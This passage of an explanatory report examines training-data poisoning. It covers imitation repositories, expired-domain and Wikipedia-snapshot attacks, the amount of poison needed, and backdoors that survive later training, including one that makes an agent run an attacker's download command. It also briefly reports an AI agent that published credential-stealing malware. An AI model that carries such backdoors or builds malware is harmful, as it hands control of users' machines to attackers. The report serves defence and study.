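The developer would therefore have seen a familiar description under an unfamiliar account name. The revision history would have been little help, because the program fetched its instructions from an outside website, where the attacker could change the malware without touching the repository. Hugging Face removed the page after HiddenLayer reported it.

### Why popularity is weak evidence of safety

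The fake Privacy Filter topped Hugging Face's list of trending repositories, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names that fit one of two patterns: 504 combined a first name, a surname and three digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. The number of real victims is unknown and could be far below the number of downloads.

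The attacker presumably inflated the figures because developers use them to choose between similar pages. A cautious developer who avoided obscure repositories would have been more likely to trust this one. The inflated figures could also have led to real downloads, because the trending list showed the page to people who had not been looking for it.

Even an accurate download count is weak evidence that a model is safe. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as dangerous to load or run. One, which classifies text by emotional tone, had more than 655,000 downloads, and 449 software projects referred to it. The database had flagged it because its file format can run code on loading. Such a flag does not prove that anyone planted malicious code, but the case shows that developers continue to use a model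 after a public warning.

Nguyen and colleagues also extracted recurring patterns in how programs used the flagged models, and none included code that checked where a model came from. If developers who download datasets behave similarly, a high download count may mean only that many people trusted the earlier downloaders to have checked. Download counts still help in judging how much harm a compromised dataset could do, since more people would receive the altered files if the dataset were popular.

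The account name is a better check, although it isn't conclusive either. Hugging Face lets an organisation verify its identity by showing that it controls a web domain. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) put adoption at only 3.19%, so developers could infer almost nothing from a lack of verification at that time. A well-known name may also belong to someone else. In May 2025 a contributor to Debian, a free operating system, tried and failed to join the "debian" organisation on Hugging Face. Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, concluded that whoever held the name had not linked it to Debian's web domain. He created a temporary organisation called "DebianOrg" while he worked on claiming the proper name. There was no sign of malice, but the real project temporarily had the less convincing name. Developers can avoid some of this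 confusion by following a link from the curator's website or paper instead of searching the repository.

Hugging Face can remove an imitation quickly once it knows about it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that published a credential-stealing imitation of a Llama model in November 2026. Five hours later, the same account had a new name and a second malicious model, for which the site showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog, the security company that discovered the campaign, found no real victims. Both models contained hostile code that JFrog could identify. With an imitation dataset, the only evidence might be altered rows, and an investigator would need a trustworthy copy of the original to find them.

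## Changing the web content a dataset points to or copies

An attacker can also change a dataset by altering the websites its content comes from. Carlini and colleagues studied two such attacks. In split-view poisoning, the attacker replaces an image after a curator has listed its address, so later downloaders receive something the curator never saw. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page just before someone copies it into a snapshot.

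Neither attack requires a password, a software flaw or help from the curator. The researchers assumed an attacker with little money or skill, who knew only what the curator and the website had published.

### Links that outlast a domain's owner

People rent web domains for limited periods, and if a holder stops paying, anyone can register the name. The new holder then controls every address under it, including those of images a dataset curator listed years earlier. Curators rarely revise a dataset of links after publishing it, so downloaders keep requesting images from those addresses.

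A domain's new holder can return any image but can't change the caption, which is in the curator's files. The list is public, though, so they can read the captions before buying. Someone who wants a model to mistake a particular picture for an apple can look for cheap domains whose image captions mention apples. They don't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download made while they hold the domain will include their images.

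### How much of a dataset was for sale

Carlini and colleagues measured the exposure of ten datasets. They used two data centres to look up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked whether a registrar was offering the name for sale, leaving out names held by speculators, which are often expensive and slow to buy. They ranked the domains by the number of images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000.

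| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
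| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

The paper's text gives a slightly higher range for the last column, from 0.02% to 0.79%. In both, the old face datasets had the largest shares for sale, but the newer datasets had the largest numbers of images for sale. FaceScrub's 0.61% is about 600 images, while 0.01% of LAION-2B-en is more than 230,000.

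A dataset can be vulnerable on the day it comes out. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, during the study, and the researchers found that same day that $1,000 would buy the domains hosting 0.1% of its images. The curators had taken nearly a year to collect the dataset, so some of the first domains they visited had already expired.

The paper's best-known estimate is that, at July 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset. LAION-400M has about 400 million pairs of images and captions, so 0.01% is about 40,000 pairs, at roughly 0.15 cents each. An attacker would have to renew the domains every year until the intended victim downloaded the dataset.

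### Who was still downloading

Expired domains in an old dataset can do harm only if people are still downloading it. To find out how many were, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset: the three with the most images and three chosen at random. For twelve months from August 2022, their server logged every request to these domains. It received about 15 million requests a month, including many from web crawlers and ordinary visitors.

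The researchers counted a dataset download only when an internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their six domains, including at least one from each, and those images made up at least half of its requests to the domains. By this strict test, people downloaded CC-3M at least 29 times a month and LAION-400M at least ten times a month. Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

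The true number was probably higher, because the test missed anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses. It also missed people who downloaded only part of a dataset, as many users of the billion-image datasets do. The requests it counted were very likely real downloads, since they followed the order of the dataset's list. That order is random, so a visitor without the list would have had no reason to follow it.

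The researchers returned a "not found" error for every image. They also looked for signs that anyone else had tried the attack. In CC-3M, where they had the original images, they found only one domain that had changed hands and now returned different pictures. It belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

LAION-400M was harder to check because 183 million of its images, on 4.2 million domains, had changed by August 2022. The researchers examined a few thousand of the dataset's domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This makes a large attack before that date unlikely, but they could easily have missed a small one.

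### Training a model on altered images

Carlini and colleagues trained a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text, to see what a few altered images could do. They made the changes in their own copy of LAION-400M, using only captions whose images were on domains for sale. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they found 1,000 captions containing the word and replaced their images with a single unrelated picture. They also paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions marked as unsafe in the dataset. The domains for each set of ten would have cost no more than $1,000.

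The trained model gave the attacker's label to the chosen picture in six of ten cases. In the other test, a safety filter built on the model rejected nine of the ten harmless pictures. The 1,000 images for each target made up only 0.00025% of the dataset. The researchers tested all twenty targets in a single training run to save money, so the results don't show how much the success rate would vary between runs.

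The researchers showed that they could buy the domains, that people still requested the images, and that a model trained on altered images learned the wrong associations. They never sent a poisoned image to a downloader or trained a model on data fetched from the domains they had bought. The complete attack is therefore untested, but it would very likely work, because a download tool that doesn't check hashes will save whatever image the server returns.

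### What a hash check costs

Curators can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each image with its address, so that the download tool can discard any image that doesn't match. This works as long as the curator computed the hash before the attacker gained control of the domain.

The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack succeeds only where standard protection is absent. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked that protection. PubFig and FaceScrub, the two smallest datasets in the study, did have hashes, but the researchers examined six popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one that checked them.

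After the researchers contacted the curators, CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION datasets began to offer image hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But MMC4 and OBELISC, two image datasets released after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. As of April 2025, img2dataset's public code had last changed in August 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

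LAION also reissued its largest dataset in 2024, as Re-LAION-5B. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), the new version left out 2,236 links that matched lists of known illegal content. The lists included hashes, but these identify material that somebody has already reported, so they would not detect a new image that an attacker placed at an old address.

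Hash checks are unpopular mainly because they discard so much good data. Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC-3M again in 2023 and compared it with a copy from 2018. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, often for harmless reasons such as a website resizing its pictures or saving them in a different format. A developer who enforced the check would lose 62% of the available images. For comparison, $1,000 would buy control of about 2,600 images in CC-3M. The researchers report that LAION-400M's curators made hashes optional because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

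A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or compresses an image, so checking images against perceptual hashes would discard fewer of them than checking against cryptographic hashes. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes. They detect accidental replacements, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to have nearly the same perceptual hash as the original.

### Repeat measurements in 2026

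Text datasets have the same problem. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a list of 122 million documents from German academic websites. The researchers published the documents' addresses and descriptions but not the text, because European law on redistributing such collections is unsettled. On 3 August 2026 they tried to download a sample of 20,000 documents again and estimated that 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs were still available. Only 5% of the pages and 8% of the PDFs reproduced the stored text exactly.

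Age explains much of the loss. Three quarters of the web pages captured in June 2025 were still available 14 months later, compared with 19% of those from February 2013. The check is also unreliable for PDFs, because text-recognition software gives slightly different results each time. More than half of the downloaded PDFs were identical to the originals, but only 36% of these produced the same text, so a hash of the text would reject most of the unchanged files. A hash of the PDF itself would have confirmed 23% of the PDFs on the list, almost three times as many as a hash of the text would.

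Accepting nearly identical text would help only a little. With the sample weighted to represent the full list, about 9% of web pages and 25% of PDFs passed such a test. The test would also let an attacker change a few sentences in a long document.

For images, the closest thing to a repeat of the 2022 measurement is a download of DataComp, another large link-list dataset. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that img2dataset had tried 372 million of DataComp's addresses by 3 April 2026 and obtained a file from 76% of them. It could not find the domain name for 2.9% of the addresses, or 10.9 million. This is a higher share than Carlini and colleagues found for COYO-700M or any of the LAION datasets. However, a failed lookup during a huge download is weaker evidence that a domain has expired than four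 failures spread over several months. The figure also doesn't show how many of the names were for sale, and there appears to be no public repeat of that part of the 2022 study.

The missing images also differ from the rest. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared samples of DataComp images that did and did not download. The images that failed to download were larger on average, contained more faces and had higher quality scores, although the differences were small. A developer who downloads an old list therefore gets a slightly different mixture from the one the curator selected, even if nobody has tampered with the data.

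Counting failed lookups also misses expired domains that someone has already bought, since these work normally again. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports that the security company Infoblox counted about 65,000 expired domains re-registered every day in the first half of 2026, nearly a fifth of all new registrations. One buyer controlled more than 10,000 domains and had probably spent over $7 million on them. The report links these purchases to scams and malware, not to training data, but they show that criminals already buy expired domains in bulk. Similar buyers may own some of the domains that Carlini and colleagues left out because speculators held them.

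### Editing Wikipedia just before it is copied

Frontrunning needs much less control over a website than split-view poisoning does. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but volunteers usually reverse vandalism quickly, about half of it within five minutes, so an edit made at a random moment would probably disappear before anyone copied it. However, training datasets use Wikipedia's official snapshots, and Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when the snapshot software would reach each article.

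At the time of the study, Wikipedia began a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software divided the articles into blocks and copied each block in order of article number, at a nearly constant speed. The whole process took almost a day, and Wikipedia published its progress live. An attacker could therefore predict an article's turn from the previous snapshot:

*predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of the last snapshot)*

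If the software reached an article seven hours and 40 minutes into the last snapshot, it will probably reach it at the same point in the next. Suppose the next snapshot starts at midnight, an attacker inserts a false statement at 07:10, and an editor removes it at 08:00. The statement is online for only 50 minutes, but everyone who trains on that snapshot will receive it.

Wikipedia did not publish when it copied each article, so the researchers estimated this from the times of edits and whether the snapshot included them. Wikipedia must have copied an article after the last edit included in the snapshot and before the first one missing from it. These edits could be days apart, but neighbouring articles narrowed the gap. If the snapshot included a 10:00 edit to one article, the software must have copied every later article in that block after 10:00. The researchers then fitted a straight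 line through these intervals. Their estimates were on average no more than 27 minutes from the true copying time, and most predictions for the next snapshot were within about 30 minutes of the time they later estimated for it.

### How the 6.5% estimate works

A malicious edit can fail because the software has already copied the article or because an editor reverses it first. To estimate how long bad edits last, the researchers examined 18 months of Wikipedia edits and searched the comments for words that usually mark a reversal. They found that about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit before them. They then calculated the attack's success rate as follows:

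*success rate = average over all articles of (chance that no editor reverses the edit before copying) × (1 if the edit is early enough, 0 if it is too late)*

Because the exact copying times were uncertain, the researchers assumed the worst for the attacker. They counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the earliest possible copying time and survived until the latest. They tried different edit times before and after the predicted copying time. With the best timing, an attacker who made one edit to each of many typical articles could expect 6.5% of the edits to reach the snapshot.

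The estimate assumes that Wikipedia does not block the attacker or limit the number of edits, which is unrealistic for an attack on thousands of articles. The researchers also chose the best timing after seeing the data, although they expected an attacker to come close by studying earlier snapshots. However, they allowed only one attempt per article, while a determined attacker could restore an edit after it was removed. The figure is more useful as a rough estimate of a small attack's chance of success than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could corrupt.

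Smaller editions of Wikipedia may be easier to attack. The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of them more vulnerable than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so the timing of their snapshots is easier to predict. Developers of models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia because they have less other text.

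The researchers inferred all of this from public records. They did not edit Wikipedia or train a model on a poisoned snapshot. They reported the weakness to researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and the foundation's researchers acknowledged it before the paper came out.

### Changing the timing of snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to make frontrunning harder, one of which is to copy the articles in random order so that an attacker doesn't know when to edit. Editors took an average of 2.5 hours to reverse a bad edit, though a few slow cases raised that average well above the median of five minutes. If Wikipedia spread the copying randomly over 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have roughly a 10% chance of being copied, provided that the attacker did not keep restoring it from other accounts.

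The other proposal is to copy the articles as usual but hold the snapshot back for a day. Before releasing it, Wikipedia would apply any corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime. The researchers estimate that a one-day wait would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. The corrections must come from trusted editors because an attacker who could submit late changes might use them to delete good text.

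Both changes would have far smaller drawbacks for developers than hash checks do, because they would make the text slightly older rather than discard most of it. Neither protects articles that few people watch or catches a subtle falsehood that an editor reads and accepts.

### Why raw web crawls are harder to protect

These defences rely on a version of the content that somebody has reason to trust. For a link-list dataset, that is the image the curator first collected. For Wikipedia, it is the article after editors have had time to review it. A raw web crawl has no such version. If a page is already poisoned when the crawler first visits, a hash of the page will match the poisoned text. Delaying the release doesn't help either, because nobody reviews the web as a whole and an attacker who owns the site can leave the text there indefinitely.

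Attackers can also plant text in public comments on sites they don't control. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such text would end up in a training dataset. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. In simulated tests, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the page's text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the kind of filters used for Olmo 3. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.13%, or one success for every 770 pages the attacker tries.

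That success rate is much lower than the 6.5% for Wikipedia, but there are far more pages to try. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's source collection, and nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so their estimate may be too high if many sites block automated comments. It also applies to only one set of filters. The same method showed that online advertisements were a poor way to insert text, because their text did not appear in the pages that Common Crawl saves.

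Propaganda sites provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, examined the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish large numbers of machine-generated articles. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", but there is less evidence that models have learned from this material. Most of the articles were too recent to be in the training data of the model it tested, Meta's Llama 3.1. The model also failed to reproduce text from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages early enough for the model to have trained on them. It did complete a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost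 word for word. That suggests the model had trained on the article, but not that anyone had put the article online to influence AI training.

Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust a picture and caption only if they appear together on many separate websites, so an attacker would have to control more sites. Developers could apply the same rule to claims in text, but it would be weak against an operation like Pravda, which already runs many sites and can publish the same claim on all of them.

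## How much poisoned data it takes to change a model

An attacker who can add text to a dataset still has to add enough to change what a model learns. Researchers study how much that takes by poisoning a dataset themselves, training a model on it and testing the result. The amount depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do and on how the developer trains the model afterwards.

### From a percentage to a count

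Until recently, researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, planted several kinds of backdoor in language models by poisoning 0.1% of the training text.

Even 0.1% becomes a lot of text as models grow. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens for every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model). By this rule, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. To poison 0.1% of them, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of roughly a thousand words each. Poisoning 0.1% of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would take almost nine million such documents. If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, the growth of datasets would protect developers.

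Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so they couldn't test how the effect of poisoning would change if the dataset grew with the model. More clean text might dilute the poison, but larger models also learn more from each example, which could cancel out the dilution.

### What 250 documents did

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported the largest test so far in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text.

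The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data, and trained three models for each number, making 72 models in total.

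The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To test it, the researchers added the trigger to 300 prompts and calculated how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so it is low for ordinary prose and high for random tokens. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

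With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share of poison in the largest model's data was tiny:

*250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens*

*420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%*

For the smallest model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data. The share of poisoned data therefore differed more than twentyfold between the two models, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both. It also began working at a similar stage of training, after the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

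A likely reason is that clean text gives the model no information about the trigger. If a phrase appears only in poisoned documents, adding more clean pages won't contradict what the model learned from those documents. Some dilution may still occur, but Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for it by learning more efficiently.

### How far the result extends

A fixed count is much worse for developers than a fixed percentage, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant text without requiring more poison. Planting 250 documents in a web crawl could still take a lot of work. Graf and colleagues estimated that comments would succeed on one page in every 770, and at that rate an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages. Many comments would also be far shorter than the documents in the experiment. The attack would be much easier for someone who controls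 a few websites or publishes a dataset directly.

The largest dataset in the experiment was also small by current standards. The main pretraining mixture for Olmo 3 is more than 20 times as large. Nothing in the results suggests that the pattern would change at that size, but nobody has published a test.

Gibberish is also easy to teach and not very useful to most attackers. It could disrupt a service, but users would notice it immediately. The researchers chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining, without first turning each model into a chatbot.

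The researchers tested one other behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they started with a half-trained version of Pythia, an openly documented model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with poisoned data. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Bunching many of them together made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model has to be updated on poisoned data a certain number of separate times.

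The researchers then trained the German-switching models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. They compared only three mixtures and did not claim to know why some backdoors lasted longer.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Adding trusted examples to a suspect dataset would therefore not make it safe, although fine-tuning datasets are often small enough for a person to read much of the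 data.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that makes a model useful. They call this an open question and say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, although Hu and colleagues cite their study as evidence that such backdoors do survive.

### A backdoor that survives later training

Hu and colleagues tested the complete training sequence in October 2026. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. This later training used examples of good answers, then pairs of better and worse responses, then practice on tasks that a program could mark automatically.

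The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker, who could change it at any time. This is far more dangerous than making a model output gibberish, because the attacker would gain control of the user's computer. It is also harder, since the model has to produce a working command in a format it learned only after the poisoning.

The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of triggered prompts when the trigger was an ordinary string in a file path, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string.

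Both figures count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues argue that this is realistic because an agent in use would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. It does make the result look stronger than the risk from a single request, though. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 8% per try would be enough to produce the headline figure:

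*1 − (1 − 0.08)³² ≈ 0.93*

If some prompts were more vulnerable than others, the average rate per try would be higher, so it could be anywhere from about 8% to 92.7%. Even 8% would be a serious flaw in an agent that handles thousands of requests a day.

The controls make it very likely that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained on clean data never produced the command, with or without the trigger. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was absent.

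The attack also succeeded more often on larger models. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect models at the scale of commercial systems to be at least as vulnerable, but those are orders of magnitude larger than any they tested. In a 2026 survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning attacks and found that effectiveness varied a great deal between models and did not rise steadily with size. Some of those attacks edited a model directly instead of poisoning its data, so the results don't contradict Hu and colleagues, but they weaken any general rule that larger models are more vulnerable.

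### The same results as amounts of text

Hu and colleagues, who reported the 92.7% result, used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as Souly and colleagues did in the 250-document study. Their poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, spread over roughly 500,000 short documents. The two results are easy to confuse because both studies describe the amount of poison as small.

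They also tried lower rates, but only with the rare trigger and the largest model. The lowest was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents. This is close to the amount of text in the 250-document attack, but it had a much weaker effect.

| Experiment | Amount of poison | Poison rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger, tested before any later training |
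| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, ordinary trigger | 100 million tokens | 0.1% | Command on 92.7% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare trigger | 100 million tokens | 0.1% | Command on 10.5% of prompts |
| The same, one run | 10 million tokens | 0.01% | Command on 0.8% of prompts |
| The same, one run | 500,000 tokens | 0.0005% | Command on 1.4% of prompts |

The results at the two lowest poisoning rates are too uncertain to rank. The test had about 1,000 prompts, so 0.8% is about eight successes and 1.4% about 14, and each figure comes from one training run. Repeated runs can differ widely. The three runs at a poisoning rate of 0.1% averaged 10.5% success, but one reached 20%. Still, a trace of the backdoor can survive at the lowest rates, since the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

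Nobody has reported how the ordinary trigger performs at low poisoning rates. At 0.1%, the ordinary trigger was almost nine times as successful as the rare one, so it might also do better at 0.0005%, though this is a guess.

It is also unclear whether the attack on agents requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed percentage of the training data. Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results, like those of Zhang and colleagues, can't distinguish between the two. Against a model trained on all of FineWeb, an attacker might need the same 500,000 documents or, at a constant 0.1%, as many as 75 million. Planting 500,000 documents on other people's websites would already be a large operation, though a network that publishes machine-written articles in bulk could manage it, while almost no one could plant 75 million.

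### Poison in two fine-tuning datasets

Developers often fine-tune a model in several stages with data from different curators. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues examined what happens when an attacker poisons more than one stage. They used a Llama model and three sizes of Qwen3, and built the training data from public collections, including HH-RLHF.

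In the first stage, each model trained on 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. The researchers altered some of the refusals so that the model would comply when a trigger phrase was present. Altering 90 refusals, which was 2% of them and 0.4% of all 24,500 examples, was enough for a success rate above 90%.

The models then learned from pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. When these pairs contained no poisoned data, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero in every model. A developer who tested only the finished model would have concluded that the first dataset was harmless or that later training had repaired the damage.

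Poisoned pairs brought the backdoor back. The researchers tried two ways of learning from the pairs. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from the pairs themselves. These are the results for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Refusals poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
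| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget does better by dividing it between the stages. The comparison is a little misleading, because the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes and don't add up to a single budget. The table does show that about 22 altered refusals made a noticeable difference to an attack on the preference pairs.

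The other method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gives clearer evidence that the backdoor had been dormant. Here the pairs train a separate model to score responses, and the main model is then trained to get high scores. Poisoning 5% of the pairs had almost no effect on its own, and the same was true of poisoning the refusals. Doing both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. Since neither poisoned dataset was enough alone, the first must have had a lasting effect on the model that the second activated.

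This kind of attack requires someone to poison both datasets with the same trigger and hope that a developer uses them together. When the researchers gave each stage its own trigger, to simulate two unconnected attackers, the backdoors worked mostly independently and the earlier one remained weak. Adding a clean DPO stage before a poisoned PPO stage also largely prevented the revival.

### Why clean training removes some backdoors and not others

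Hu et al. and Sanderson et al. both used DPO to train their poisoned models on clean preference pairs from HH-RLHF. The backdoor almost vanished in Sanderson et al.'s models, but in Hu et al.'s largest model, its success rate with the ordinary trigger fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%.

The most plausible explanation is that the HH-RLHF pairs cover one behaviour but not the other. Training on them teaches a model which responses to difficult or harmful requests people prefer. This conflicts with a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, even if the trigger never appears in the pairs. It does not conflict with a backdoor that makes an agent run a download command, because the pairs are conversations and have little to do with operating a computer. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the amount of poison and the stage at which it was introduced, so this comparison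 is only suggestive.

How the poisoned documents are written also matters. Hu and colleagues compared documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact with documents that imitated a conversation in which the agent obeyed. With the ordinary trigger, the factual version reached 92.7% and the imitation 3.2%. They suggest that imitation trains a habit of responding that later conversations can overwrite, while the model stores a stated fact as information about the world, which clean training doesn't change if it never mentions the subject.

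This would also explain why the backdoor barely showed after pretraining and emerged only when the model began training on examples of good answers. The model had already learned the false fact but could not yet act as an agent. In this case, the developer's clean training gave it the skill it needed to carry out the attack.

Models forget all backdoors to some extent. The German-switching test showed that a model can gradually lose a behaviour simply because it no longer sees examples of it. Larger models may forget less, which Hu and colleagues suggest as a reason why attacks succeed more often on them. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which backdoors were more persistent in larger models, although Hubinger's team added those backdoors after pretraining.

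Developers can't use these findings to predict whether a particular backdoor will survive clean safety training, because they would need to know what the attacker wanted. The training helps against poison that makes a model unsafe in ways it covers, but much less against behaviour its designers did not anticipate.

### False information without a trigger

Some attackers would rather change what a model tells everyone. Alber and colleagues (2025) studied this risk in medicine by simulating an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. The trade article *How data poisoning works*, from Professional Security, cites a simulation of this kind as evidence that poisoning could endanger public health.

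The 250-document result may not apply to false information. A made-up trigger appears nowhere else in the data, but a false claim about a common drug has to compete with every accurate page about that drug, and the number of those pages grows with the dataset. An attacker might therefore need more poisoned documents for a well-covered subject than for an obscure one. However, false information doesn't need a trigger to take effect, so a doctor or patient could receive the false answer after asking a normal question.

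### The official claim that poisoning is already happening

Attacks on training data are no longer confined to experiments, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, March 2026 guidance from the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre that agencies in eight countries endorsed. The guidance states that "adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". It attributes this to "joint reporting on AI data security" and names no attacker, dataset or model.

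The joint reporting is probably *AI Data Security*, an information sheet that the NSA and its partners published in May 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which also published it, lists poisoned data as one of the sheet's three main subjects, along with the data supply chain and data drift over time. In its summary of the sheet, *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, CADE says the attacks "are not hypothetical" because some cost as little as $60. That figure matches Carlini and colleagues' estimate for buying expired domains, which shows that an attack would be cheap but not that one has taken place.

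Intelligence agencies may know of cases they can't publish. But without details, outsiders can't tell whether the claim refers to a secret investigation, propaganda on the web, or an overstated account of laboratory work.

The same guidance cites unnamed research from 2025 in which "several organisations" had been victims of poisoning. In the original version, from October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) put the share at around 25% of organisations. The revision also replaced two other survey percentages, on data leaks and breaches, with words such as "majority" and "several", so the agencies may have wanted to rely less on survey figures in general and may not have had particular doubts about poisoning.

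The figure probably came from a survey by ISMS.online, a company that sells software for complying with security standards. For *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025), a market research firm questioned 3,001 information security workers, two thirds of them in the UK and the rest in the US. When asked what incidents their organisations had experienced in the previous 12 months, 26% chose AI data poisoning. The agencies don't identify their source, but the survey closely matches their figure in number, subject and year.

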